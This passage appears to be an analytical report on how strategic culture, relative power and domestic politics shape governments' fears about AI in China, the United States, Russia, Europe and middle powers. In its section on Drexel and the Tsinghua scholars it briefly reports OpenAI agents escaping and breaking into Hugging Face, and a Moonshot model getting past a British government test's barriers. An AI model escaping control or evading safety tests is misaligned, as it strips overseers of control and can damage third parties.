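This concern has grown over several years. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the regulator warned about power-seeking AI in 2024 and sharpened the warning a year later by adding the possibility of a sudden leap in machine intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the authorities wanted to guard against risks to human survival. In May 2026 three government bodies told developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from bad behaviour. Xi has adopted some of this language, saying at his meeting with Trump on 19 November that the two countries should make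 sure AI always stays under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Chinese officials do not see this as a reason to slow down. The committee gives development and security equal weight, yet also calls innovation the first priority. These positions are easier to reconcile if backwardness is itself a security risk, since a country that depends on foreign chips can be cut off from them. The committee lists foreign export controls among the safety risks of AI, under supply chains. Chen also wants more research on chips and basic software as part of the response to the dangers he describes. On this view, a pause could make China less safe even if it prevented some accidents.

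Beijing has delayed AI once, though. In 2023 Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the internet regulator finished its rules for generative AI. The chatbots wrote text for the general public, so the authorities had good reason to think about rumours and forbidden opinions, and nobody expected these products to escape human control. Concern about domestic order therefore probably contributed to the delay, whereas concern about loss of control has so far led to standards, tests and duties for developers.

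Chen's and Xi's statements fit accounts of Chinese strategic culture, but the fit is weak evidence that culture shaped them. Chen's first and fourth risks match the beliefs about sovereignty and dominant powers that scholars attribute to China. They also resemble two of the three strands that Johnston found in Chinese strategic culture. Chen's worry about ideological infiltration recalls the Leninist fear of contamination, and his complaint about export controls is ordinary power politics. Xi presents AI as a public good for all countries, which is closer to the liberal strand. With three strands to choose from, a scholar can find a cultural source for almost anything a Chinese official says.

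### The United States in 140 Chinese articles on military AI

Chinese military writing shows more clearly how the United States figures in these fears. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines every article in China's largest academic database with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. There were 140 such articles from 1988 to 2022, totalling more than 800,000 characters. Most of the writers were officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics, and most worked for Chinese military institutes, universities or companies. The researcher reviewed each article and used the program Weiciyun to count words and find which ones appeared beside "USA".

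Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States. Its name is among the 20 most frequent words, excluding the search terms and "AI", and appears more often than the names of all other countries combined. Words that often appear near "USA" include "research", "military", "publishes" and "proposes", so much of the coverage seems to be about what Americans were planning.

The study concludes that Chinese strategists see the United States as both a rival to measure against and a model to copy. Their interest in military AI was slight until 2015, then grew quickly after two shocks. First, the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy, which many Chinese strategists understood as a plan to use AI to stay ahead of China and Russia. Then, in 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program defeated the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. The most cited of the 140 articles explains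 how AlphaGo worked and what it could mean for military command. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University, who co-wrote it, argued elsewhere that a country that fell behind in military AI might never catch up, because war might not leave it enough time.

Wang Li, from a state-owned defence electronics company, made the same point with the maxim "Being backward means being under the control of others." Johnston looks for axioms of this kind. The maxim also shows how anxiety and imitation can go together, because an engineer who believes it will study the leading country closely and copy whatever seems to work. Soviet theorists of the 1970s studied American weapons trials in much the same way. Li Hao and Du Yanbo were less eager and warned that reforms based on inflated hopes for AI would bring confusion, but the study found few other Chinese writers who shared their caution.

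The main evidence that China's government copied American AI policy is a sequence of documents. In 2016 the White House published two reports on AI, and Chinese strategists took them as a sign that Washington was making AI a national strategy. In July 2017 China's State Council issued a national plan, and foreign analysts found that its goals and recommendations closely resembled those in the White House reports.

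The word counts can't establish that part of the argument. The study describes no coding scheme for separating admiration from fear or from mere reporting, and a writer who lists American drone projects raises the count whatever he feels about them. The United States also publishes far more about its military plans than most countries do, so it is the easiest to write about. No one has shown that the 140 writers drafted the 2017 plan, and any two governments promoting AI would probably both call for research money, data and trained staff. The counts do support the more modest conclusion that Chinese specialists up to 2022 thought about military AI largely by watching the United States and believed they were behind.

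It is less certain that they still believe this, since Chinese models have improved greatly since 2022. Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, says that each side now fears falling behind and feels pressure to spend more when the other deploys new systems. He discusses accidental escalation more than the older articles do, and thinks it becomes more dangerous at each higher level of war. On the battlefield, AI mostly makes sensors and weapons faster. Across a whole theatre, it may speed up events until commanders can no longer contain an isolated clash. At the nuclear level, better reconnaissance might let the stronger side find the missiles that the weaker side relies on for retaliation, and the weaker side might then feel it had to use them before it lost them. Qi fears that both countries could succeed in the AI race and still become less secure.

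### Drexel and the Tsinghua scholars

Bill Drexel, an American analyst, thinks Chinese carelessness is the greater danger. His report *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists three ways to influence catastrophic risks from AI: agreements between governments, meetings between companies, and each country's safety culture. Safety culture, which is distinct from strategic culture, means roughly how engineers, managers and officials behave when something might go wrong. Drexel believes China's safety culture is deficient despite the government's regulations, and that it is probably the largest source of risk of the three.

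He therefore thinks that spreading American AI around the world may do more for safety than limited agreements with Beijing. Many developing countries suspect that safety rules would hold them back, and he says China has encouraged this suspicion to America's disadvantage. He also argues that near parity with an uncooperative China would be dangerous, because each side would lower its standards to keep up. He does not reject all talks, however, and rates the chance of cooperation on catastrophic risks as "medium-low", higher than for military norms, genetic engineering or surveillance.

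Drexel supports his view of Chinese values partly with China's record in genetic research and its control of reproduction. These cases show that the state was willing to override individuals for its own goals. They are less useful for predicting whether a Chinese laboratory would ignore a failed safety test. His example of software that escaped its makers' control comes from Russia, whose 2017 NotPetya malware also damaged Russia itself.

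Scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing instead see the danger in how two suspicious governments react to each other. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the university's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that talk of a race leads officials to see even precautions as hostile moves, and that they may mistake a system failure for an attack. For example, AI software running a Chinese power grid might fail during a dispute over Taiwan, and the operators might be unable to explain why. Officials who already expect an American cyberattack may retaliate before the engineers find the fault, even if neither side has been unusually careless.

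Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the same centre, wants the two countries to see themselves as "co-risk bearers". Sun's list of shared dangers includes loss of control over advanced systems, biological weapons, terrorists who use AI, and deepfakes that erode public trust. The evidence for this common ground comes mostly from unofficial talks. The centre and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds since October 2019, and Xiao reports that many experts on both sides have similar worries. Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety group Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them.

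People who attend 14 rounds of talks about shared risks are likely to believe in them, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the generals and ministers who do not attend think. The Tsinghua centre also does research for Chinese ministries. Xiao criticises Washington for treating AI as a security matter but says little about officials in Beijing, who do the same.

Recent accidents don't show that Drexel is right. In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI escaped and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models. The following month Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the barriers of a British government test. American companies have the most capable models and may disclose more of their failures, so these accidents don't show that they are more careless than Chinese companies. Still, anyone who expects an American lead to keep the world safe has to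 explain why the worse of these two escapes was American. China's new rules don't prove Drexel wrong either, because he objects to what people do despite the rules. Comparing the two safety cultures would require accident reports from both countries that follow the same standard.

Drexel and Xiao could both be right, because a country can face danger from careless developers and a suspicious rival at the same time. But if Drexel is right about China, his remedy of a faster American effort would give careless Chinese developers a reason to hurry, a drawback he underrates. He replies that the race is already under way and that there is no better alternative. That reply is weaker if China's pace depends on America's, as the 140 articles suggest by repeatedly citing American progress as a reason for China to move faster.

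### Where the two lists overlap

| Danger | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Losing to the rival | Trump's first concern, backed by export controls | Chen's fourth risk; the main theme of the 140 military articles |
| Attack by terrorists or criminals | The Action Plan calls for tests and DNA screening; Trump says little about it | TC260 warns that AI lets unskilled people launch complex cyberattacks; Sun adds terrorism and biology |
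| Loss of human control | Trump mocked the warnings in September and urged care in November | A leading concern of TC260 and one Xi has raised; missing from Chen's six headings |
| Accidental escalation | Mostly a matter for the Pentagon | Qi and Xiao stress it |
| Disorder at home | A minor theme | Chen's first risk |

The United States and China each fear losing to the other, but this gives them little to negotiate about, because whatever reassures one side alarms the other. Accidents give them more to negotiate about because they can hurt both countries. If an AI system escapes in California and damages banks in New York and Shanghai, both governments lose, and either could help the other by warning it, with little harm to itself. The same is true of a terrorist with a new virus. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which fits this pattern.

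The United States and China both fear that AI will help criminals hack hospitals and power stations, but both also want to be able to hack each other's networks. Each could gain from telling the other about a newly discovered software flaw, unless its own spies were using it.

Governments that say similar things about AI do not necessarily act together. More than 20 countries recently called for advanced AI to remain under human direction, which is close to what Xi told Trump in Shenzhen. Neither China nor the United States signed, according to Mint.

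### Suspicion of each other's proposals

Chinese state media quickly interpreted the American calls for a slowdown as a plot. The Global Times, a Party newspaper, called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook" for keeping China out of advanced AI. China Daily described the three companies' statements as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The newspapers attributed a common plan to the American government and the companies, but the two publicly disagreed. Trump, who was in Ireland, rejected the slowdown on the day the Global Times published its editorial.

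Beijing has publicly acknowledged the danger. On 15 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported. He wanted the United Nations to take the main role. Chinese officials can believe in the danger and still distrust the people who propose a remedy, and they have some grounds for doing so. Washington restricts China's access to chips in the name of national security, so they can easily imagine a safety agreement that does the same. At the UN Security Council in September, Chinese ambassador Fu Cong accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to pursue "digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

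The evidence of American suspicion is more scattered. After the September summit with Xi, Trump told reporters that the United States would not slow down. "They want to stop our progress", he said in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, because America was leading China by a lot. He may have meant the Chinese, or the American critics he had attacked all month. The White House was clearer in the Action Plan, where it complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome rules and that Chinese companies had tried to shape those bodies' standards. It told officials to counter Chinese influence there. China has proposed a new international body. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported in 2025 that Xi wanted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation to help set rules, and that Chinese officials had suggested basing it in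 Shanghai.

Much of the American opposition has little to do with China. At the Security Council, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the American people's representatives would regulate for Americans and that other countries should do the same for their own people, as quoted in News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). He would presumably say the same to any country. Scholars usually describe China as the defender of absolute sovereignty and the United States as believing that the era of absolute sovereignty is over, but on AI the American official invoked sovereignty while his Chinese counterpart asked for global rules.

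Trump puts the American lead in AI at one to two years. If someone proposed a one-year pause in training larger models, a Chinese official might object that it would keep China behind for another year while American companies went on selling their better models abroad. An American official might object that Chinese engineers would use the year to copy American methods and build data centres, eliminating the lead by the time training resumed. Each thinks the pause would favour the other country, and they can't both be right. Neither has considered that a pause might prevent accidents, which would benefit both countries.

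## What Russia, Europe and other states fear from AI

No government outside the United States and China can realistically expect to lead in AI, and many worry about depending on whoever does. Russian, French and Indian officials all talk about this danger, although their countries' strategic traditions have little in common. All three countries rely on foreign chips, which probably explains the worry better than culture does. Culture may explain more about their other fears, and about why governments in similar positions respond differently.

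### Russia and the foreign "button"

*Etched in Stone* (Rumer and Sokolsky, 2020) traces Russian strategic culture to open terrain, a long history of wars with European powers, and the elite's belief that the West is permanently hostile. Distance helped save the country from Napoleon in 1812 and Hitler in 1941, so its leaders prize strategic depth, meaning territory an invader has to cross. Many of them rose through the Soviet security services and armed forces, and they blame the Soviet collapse on Western subversion. They remember the West broadcasting hostile propaganda and withholding advanced technology to extract political concessions.

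Distance doesn't protect a country from software, and it protects less than it used to from missiles. Rumer (2026), in *Belligerent and Beleaguered*, expects Europe's new long-range weapons to make Russian leaders feel insecure even if Russia regains a buffer.

President Vladimir Putin described the danger from AI in similar terms at a Moscow conference on 26 November 2026. *IN BRIEF*, a summary by the Russian state news agency TASS, reports him saying that Russia must not again face a situation where someone presses a "button" and everything stops working. He thought it just as dangerous that foreigners might covertly use the software for their own purposes. He warned that a model trained on foreign values passes them on to millions of users, and he called Russian training data a matter of "the sovereignty of our thinking and our values". Loss of human control was a smaller theme, though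 Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026) reports that he wanted to define which actions AI agents may not take without supervision.

Russia's fear of being cut off from foreign AI has a recent cause. Western technology companies left the country after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the updated national AI strategy that Putin approved in February 2024 cited restrictions by "unfriendly countries", TASS reported. Any government that had just lost its suppliers would worry about losing others, whether or not it remembered invasions like Napoleon's. Sanctions do less to explain Russia's fear that AI will spread foreign values, which closely resembles its old complaint about Western radio. But that fear may also have a cause other than strategic culture, since a government that censors its own press has an obvious reason to want control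 of chatbots.

Russia adopted its first AI law in July 2026 (Xinhua, *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models*, 2026). A "sovereign" model must be developed by a Russian company that controls it throughout its life and runs it in Russian data centres. A "national" model also needs a Russian developer but may contain foreign open-source parts. Both kinds must conform to Russia's traditional moral and spiritual values, and the government may require state bodies to use only these models.

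The "national" category is a compromise forced by Russia's dependence on foreign technology. The oil company Rosneft had called purely Russian development technically unfeasible, according to the Czech television report *Rusko v AI zaostává. Putin se bojí cizích hodnot* (ČT24), and Russian firms make heavy use of the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. Bikbov (2026), in *Искусственный, суверенный, свой*, adds that even GigaChat, which the bank Sber built from scratch, depends on foreign hardware, because Russia's large models run on American chips that importers obtain without the makers' consent. Under its industrial plan, Russia aims to master 28-nanometre chips, a technology that dates from 2011, by 2030, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*.

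ČT24 notes that Chinese regulators require Chinese models to reflect "core socialist values". If Putin feared foreign values in general, Qwen should worry him as much as ChatGPT does. Perhaps he distrusts Western values in particular, as Rumer and Sokolsky's account would predict, or has no alternative to the Chinese models.

Russia's military use of AI only partly fits the holistic Soviet style that Adamsky described. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari et al., 2026), a student project commissioned by the UN's disarmament research institute, finds that Russian forces in Ukraine have instead turned to software for single tasks. Glaz, for example, extracts coordinates from drone video, and Groza does the firing calculations. National planning looks more like the Soviet style. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington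 think tank CSIS, describes a single programme that covers computing power, training, regulation and the production of 130,000 large drones a year.

Putin insists that Russia itself must set the safety requirements for its AI models, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). Moscow also sees no need for new rules on autonomous weapons, according to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026). Relative power alone doesn't obviously predict these positions, because a country several years behind might gain from rules that slowed the leaders. But it would gain nothing if the leaders cheated, and Russian officials generally expect the West to cheat.

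### Rights, restraint and autonomy in Europe

The EU's institutions have no army and treat AI mainly as a product that could harm people's health, safety or rights. But they have compromised on rights when they feared falling behind. Tran (2026) recounts in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that early drafts of the AI Act contained strict requirements for explainable systems. The final act permits disclosure only when it is "strictly necessary", and Tran expects companies to block many requests by claiming trade secrets. In a 2022 survey, half of the AI start-ups that responded thought the act would slow innovation in the EU, and 16 per cent were considering stopping AI work or moving abroad.

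Beliefs about force matter more in national defence ministries. Comparing Germany and Britain is a useful way to study them, because both are rich NATO members that see Russia as a threat. *Multi-layered discourse shaping military AI*, a student thesis from the University of Tartu in Estonia, uses the two countries to test the realist prediction that any state with enough resources will develop military AI. It argues that the factors realists consider important can't explain why one country has gone further than the other, because the two share those factors.

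The thesis divides each country's public discussion into layers. The dominant way of talking about military AI is nearest the surface, while strategic culture and "sociotechnical imaginaries", a society's shared visions of the future that technology should bring, are deeper. The thesis measures adoption by the number of military AI applications, expert assessments, and whether the armed forces have specific policies, instructions and doctrines for AI. Public discussion in Germany was cautious and adoption was limited, while in Britain discussion was favourable and adoption was comprehensive. The thesis concludes that ideas explain this difference better than realism does.

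Two countries are too few to support that conclusion firmly, and these two are less alike than the design requires. Britain has nuclear weapons, military commitments around the world and an unusually close intelligence partnership with the United States. Germany has none of these, so a realist could also explain why Britain adopted more. The measure of adoption also includes policies and doctrines, which are themselves official discourse. A government that talks enthusiastically about military AI will tend to publish more of them, so the measure itself may produce some of the correlation between talk and practice. Johnston made a similar objection to the first generation of research on strategic culture.

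*The Very Long Game* (2024), a collection of 25 country studies from the Defense AI Observatory in Hamburg, gives a similar picture of Germany and Britain. In the chapter on Germany, Borchert, Schütz and Verbovszky describe an "input-driven" strategic culture, in which officials care more about whether society accepts military power as legitimate than about what that power can achieve. Officials therefore treat AI as a subordinate tool that must always have a human in the loop. The best-known German applications are modest: software that uses public sources to give early warning of crises, warning receivers for helicopters, and image processing for missiles. The chapter estimates spending on AI software at about €50 million a year. In the chapter on Britain, Kenneth Payne describes experiments with drone swarms, uncrewed submarines and pilotless aircraft that accompany fighters, and doubts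 that Britain can afford its ambitions.

Germany has raised its defence spending sharply since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and this change provides a better test than the static comparison. If German forces adopt AI as fast as British ones while German officials still speak cautiously, the Russian threat will have mattered more than culture. If adoption stays slow despite the extra money, the cultural thesis will look stronger, although slow procurement could produce the same result.

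Britain's tradition of alliance with Washington also shows in its diplomacy. In February 2025 it joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, partly because it thought the text neglected national security. But Britain doesn't always follow Washington, and in November 2026 it proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI.

French leaders have preferred self-reliance since Charles de Gaulle built an independent nuclear force. Grantland and colleagues cite a 2019 report by the French armed forces ministry, which warned that failing to adopt AI would mean missing a major technological turning point. France set up a defence AI agency in 2024, signed framework agreements with the French company Mistral, and plans to invest €2 billion in defence AI by 2030. Yet the agency chose a partnership between France's Orange and the American company HP for its military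 supercomputer. As in Russia, officials who value independence have accepted partial independence because full independence was too slow or too expensive.

### States with an enemy nearby

*The Very Long Game* finds three motives for adopting military AI. Some governments, including those of Israel, India, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine, want it against a particular enemy. Others, including those of France and Italy, fear missing out, and most hope to do their present tasks better. Culture adds little to an explanation of whom the first group fears. Ukrainian officials, for example, would worry about Russian drones whatever their country's strategic culture.

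Culture could still influence what these governments expect technology to do. Israel is small, its enemies have more people, and its planners have long relied on better equipment and intelligence to make up for both. On 7 October 2023 Hamas used cheap drones to disable cameras and remote-controlled guns along the fence around Gaza. The Israeli armed forces still made heavy use of AI in the war that followed, including software that suggests targets, though leaders might have concluded from the attack that they trusted technology too much. Faith in technology may explain this, or the army may have wanted more targets than its analysts could find by hand. Either way, Israel used a new technology in battle before it had a settled theory of how to use it, as it had in Lebanon in 1982.

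Beyond India's rivalries with Pakistan and China, its officials worry that AI might let other nations dominate the country, so they invest in Indian systems and have created a defence AI council and a projects agency. This is consistent with India's long resistance to unequal treaties. It has never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. In civilian policy, India treats exclusion from AI's benefits as the main danger, under the slogan "AI for All". India has also moved closer to the United States on semiconductors and military technology, which is in tension with its wish for independence.

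Pakistan shares India's dislike of unequal treaties but expects to be the weaker side in any arms race between them. In 2013 it became the first government to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, a ban India opposes. Since 2009, however, Pakistan has blocked talks on a treaty to end production of nuclear explosive material, because the treaty would preserve what it sees as India's larger stock. Relative power is a simple explanation for both positions, since Pakistan would probably lose a race in autonomous weapons and doesn't want to freeze the nuclear one while it is behind. American drone strikes on Pakistani territory may also have made the danger of remote killing easier to imagine.

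Japan, like Germany, has restrained its armed forces since 1945, and it now faces China and a nuclear-armed North Korea. Its defence ministry adopted its first AI policy in July 2024 and presented AI partly as a remedy for the shortage of recruits in an ageing population. South Korea has the same shortage, and *The Very Long Game* suggests this could lead Seoul to adopt machines that need less human involvement. If so, the two countries may end up with similar weapons for demographic reasons, despite their very different memories of the twentieth century.

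Nearly all the armed forces in the book say that AI should assist people, not replace them, and nearly all use similar methods that learn from large amounts of data. Germany's insistence on a human in the loop is therefore less distinctive than the chapter on Germany alone would suggest. Farrell and Payne would probably attribute the similarity to international military culture. Imitation is a simpler explanation, since many of these countries copy American concepts and organisations so that their forces can work with American forces. However, the book describes these countries as they stood in late 2023 and early 2024, and the war in Ukraine has since given several governments reasons to want more autonomy.

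### Humanitarian disarmament

Austria, Brazil and Mexico have no comparable enemy nearby, and their diplomats tend to consider a weapon's effect on people before its effect on the balance of power. This approach, called humanitarian disarmament, produced treaties against landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The three countries were also leading sponsors of the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. They fear that a machine will decide whom to kill and that nobody will be held responsible. They see the threat as one to individual people, whatever their nationality. In April 2024, Austria hosted a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna, where its foreign minister compared the moment to the one Robert Oppenheimer faced with the atomic bomb.

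These states arguably give up little by holding such principles. Austria is neutral and surrounded by friendly countries, Mexico has no military rival, and neither they nor Brazil were likely to lead in autonomous weapons. Estonia is also small, but it borders Russia, and its officials see AI as a way to offset Russia's much larger army. The contrast suggests that security makes humanitarian diplomacy easier, but it doesn't explain why Austria, Mexico and Brazil put so much effort into the subject when many other safe countries do almost nothing. Mexico promoted the 1967 treaty that kept nuclear weapons out of Latin America, so its foreign ministry has trained staff, established allies and a reputation to protect. The argument that these states give up little is weakest for Brazil, which has a substantial arms industry that a ban could affect.

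### Ambiguity between Washington and Beijing

Many middle powers fear that Washington or Beijing will force them to choose between the two. Tran calls some of these countries "technological swing states" and argues that they can use this awkward position to gain influence. They have enough technical and political capacity to matter but not enough to impose rules on others.

Tran argues that the United States and China can't easily check each other's AI systems or promises. Even a developer with full access to a large model often can't explain why it gave a particular answer, and companies and governments have commercial and military reasons to keep what they do know secret. Trust therefore has to come from procedures such as audits, certificates and disclosure rules, which gives influence to countries whose institutions both sides find credible. Early commitment is also risky because it is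 uncertain which technology and rules will prevail, so a government may do better by keeping its options open.

South Korea is Tran's example of delay. It makes over 60 per cent of the world's memory chips, and more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, but the United States guarantees its security. When Washington restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. The waivers gave the companies time to move investment without offending either power.

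Singapore makes commitments more readily, but on one subject at a time. It can work with the United States on one problem and China on another because it is strong in data centres, undersea cables and rules for testing AI, which are easier to adapt than a chip factory. India tries to influence the principles behind the rules. As host of the 2023 G20 summit, it shifted discussion from precaution and security towards development and inclusion, and Tran finds similar language in later negotiations.

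The Korean case supports the theory less well than it first appears to. The United States could withdraw the waivers at any time and signalled in mid-2025 that it might. Tran also mentions that South Korea gained favourable treatment under an American chip export framework in early 2025, but this looks like a reward for loyalty, because South Korea received it as a trusted partner. Nobody knows what terms South Korea would have received if it had sided openly with the United States from the start. Its value as a chipmaker might have secured the waivers anyway.

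Tran explains ambiguity by a country's place in networks of trade and technology, and leaves open whether governments pursue it deliberately. Culture could also explain it, at least for India, which refused to join either bloc in the Cold War, when it had little technology to bargain with. Indian diplomats may now avoid siding with Washington or Beijing because they learned to regard alliances as a loss of freedom. But non-alignment also brought India aid from both superpowers, so the tradition may itself have begun as a bargaining strategy.

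South Korea is better evidence that bargaining position matters. Despite seven decades of alliance with Washington, it hedges where its factories and exports are most exposed. Taiwan makes the world's most advanced chips and trades heavily with China, but it can't stay ambiguous about a government that claims its territory, so a strong position in the chip trade isn't enough by itself. Bargaining position, including the military threat a country faces, therefore explains better than culture which countries can stay ambiguous. Culture may help explain why India presents its ambiguity as a principle, while South Korea mostly presents its own as a practical necessity.

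Ambiguity also makes a government's fears harder to identify. A Singaporean official who wants to keep working with both powers has good reason not to say which worries him more. Official texts from such countries tend to stress uncontroversial dangers, such as bias, fraud and unreliable systems, so an analyst who took these texts literally might miss the fear of being forced to choose between the powers.

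## Whether culture explains more than power, interest and leadership

South Korea's and Taiwan's choices depend more on bargaining position than on culture, and the great powers' stances on AI may have simpler causes too. Five are worth testing: relative power, economic interest, regime type, the party in office and the influence of AI companies. They imply different predictions about which governments will resist limits on AI and when they will change their minds.

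| Explanation | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Relative power | The leader resists limits and laggards seek them | A laggard that resists, or a leader that wants limits |
| Economic interest | Governments oppose rules that cost their own industries money | A government that accepts large losses for its companies |
| Regime type | Democracies and autocracies take opposite sides | A democracy and an autocracy on the same side |
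| Party in office | Policy changes soon after a change of government | A large change under the same leader |
| Company influence | Governments do what the biggest AI companies ask | A government that refuses their joint request |
| Strategic culture | Positions outlast elections and differ between countries with different beliefs about force | A rapid reversal, or one position shared by very different cultures |

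Relative power fits the headlines about Washington and Beijing, in which the leading country resists limits on AI and the country behind it asks for them. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that at the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi asked for AI to stay under human control and Trump resisted curbs.

In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that this fear grows when outsiders can't tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones. Kot adds that this difficulty depends on a country's economy as well as on the technology. In China the state can press private companies into its service, and civilian and military industry overlap. In the 1990s Washington approved exports to Chinese civilian users and refused those that would directly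 help the army. As civilian and military customers became harder to tell apart, American officials stopped trying to separate them, and in October 2022 they restricted exports of advanced chips to the whole country. Officials from almost any culture might have done the same. Kot admits that a single case can't establish the theory. The theory also doesn't explain why Americans interpreted China's economy as they did.

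### Desch's objection

Michael Desch, an American political scientist, made the best-known realist case against cultural theories in his 1998 article *Culture Clash*. He complained that culture is hard to define, and that scholars who treat each culture as unique can't easily test a finding from one country in another. He also thought cultural theorists had mostly chosen cases in which realism predicted the same behaviour. For example, a scholar might attribute Poland's tank purchases to its memory of partition and invasion, but a country with no such memory would probably buy tanks too if it bordered Russia. The same problem applies to Johnston's Ming officials, because a realist would also expect people who face Mongol raids to believe in force.

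Desch still allowed culture three supporting roles. It might explain why a government reacts slowly when the balance of power changes, why some governments ignore that balance and suffer for it, and what governments do when the balance leaves them more than one choice.

The best reply to Desch starts from the last of these roles, because it applies to AI. A realist who expects advanced AI to bring lasting military dominance should advise Washington to develop it quickly. Another realist, who expects it to escape human control, should recommend a deal with Beijing. Both care only about national survival, but they disagree because they hold different beliefs about the technology. Realism can therefore explain either policy after the fact, which is much the same fault that Desch found in cultural theories.

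*Lacunae in the Study of Culture in International Security* (Twomey, 2008) partly replies by dividing the research according to whose culture it studies. Twomey agrees with much of Desch's complaint about national strategic culture. He finds that simpler theories or material conditions often predict the same behaviour, and so gives up most claims about a national way of war. But he thinks culture explains a good deal at two other levels. National identity helps explain what a country wants, such as which territory it regards as its own. The culture of a military organisation helps explain narrower choices about tactics and weapons. Lynn Eden, for example, traced the irrationally large American nuclear arsenal partly to analysts around the US Air Force who consistently underestimated the damage from firestorms.

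### American policy under Biden and Trump

Comparing the Biden and Trump administrations tests these explanations within a single country. President Biden's 2023 order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. On 23 January 2025 he signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to end Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The party in office explains the timing far better than American beliefs about war or the American lead over China, neither of which can have changed much in three days.

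Military policy moved the same way, though more slowly. In January 2026 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy citing Trump's policy of American "dominance" in AI and promising "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" (Department of War, 2026). Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy also required "any lawful use" terms in contracts for AI services, which would stop suppliers from forbidding legal uses. In June Trump replaced Biden's national security memorandum on AI, which the White House accused of burdening the armed forces with "ideological mandates" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The new memorandum ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). In the autumn Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an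 Autonomous Warfare Command, and by December an internal memo had set deadlines for it, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets. The text describes current practice as a human starting each action, and looks ahead to systems in which AI starts the action while a human monitors it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the Joint Staff as saying the revision came out of a "multi-year process". If so, some of the work was probably done under Biden, before Trump returned to office. A spokesperson has reason to make a controversial change sound routine, but the claim is plausible, and it fits Twomey's view that military organisations have habits of their own that persist under different presidents.

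Safety policy then partly reversed while Trump was still in office, which neither party nor culture predicts. In the spring of 2026, the White House began considering reviews of new models before release. The Week quotes the journalist Tina Nguyen, who gave three reasons: Anthropic's Mythos model had frightened security officials, other countries were writing rules, and the investor David Sacks, an opponent of regulation, had lost his post as Trump's AI adviser in March.

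Sacks's departure probably mattered less than Nguyen thought. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* reports that Trump called off the signing of an order on model testing in May, hours before it was due, and told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and worried about competition with China. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* adds that Sacks had reportedly phoned him that morning to object. The Washington Post also named Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg as callers, but Musk and Meta, Zuckerberg's company, said the two men had spoken to Trump only after he had decided.

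Trump signed a weaker version of the order on 2 June. It asked companies to give the government up to 30 days with a model before release, down from up to 90 in the draft. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that Sacks called the change "a game changer", because companies could comply without delaying a release.

Analysts disagreed about which way policy was moving. The Arms Control Association saw more caution, and noted that the June memorandum prohibited unlawful surveillance of Americans. It gave this prohibition too much weight, since such surveillance was already illegal. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift from careful governance to rapid adoption. The two disagree less than they appear to, because the association compares the June measures with Trump's policy in 2025, while *Speed Over Caution*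 compares them with Biden's.

Companies seem to have shaped the June order, but they failed to win a larger request in September. *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax" after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for slower development. Sacks suggested that the companies wanted permission to form a cartel and feared lawsuits over the damage their products might do. Even if he was right about their motives, Trump refused a joint request from the most powerful companies in the industry. Companies appear to influence Trump most when they ask him to do less.

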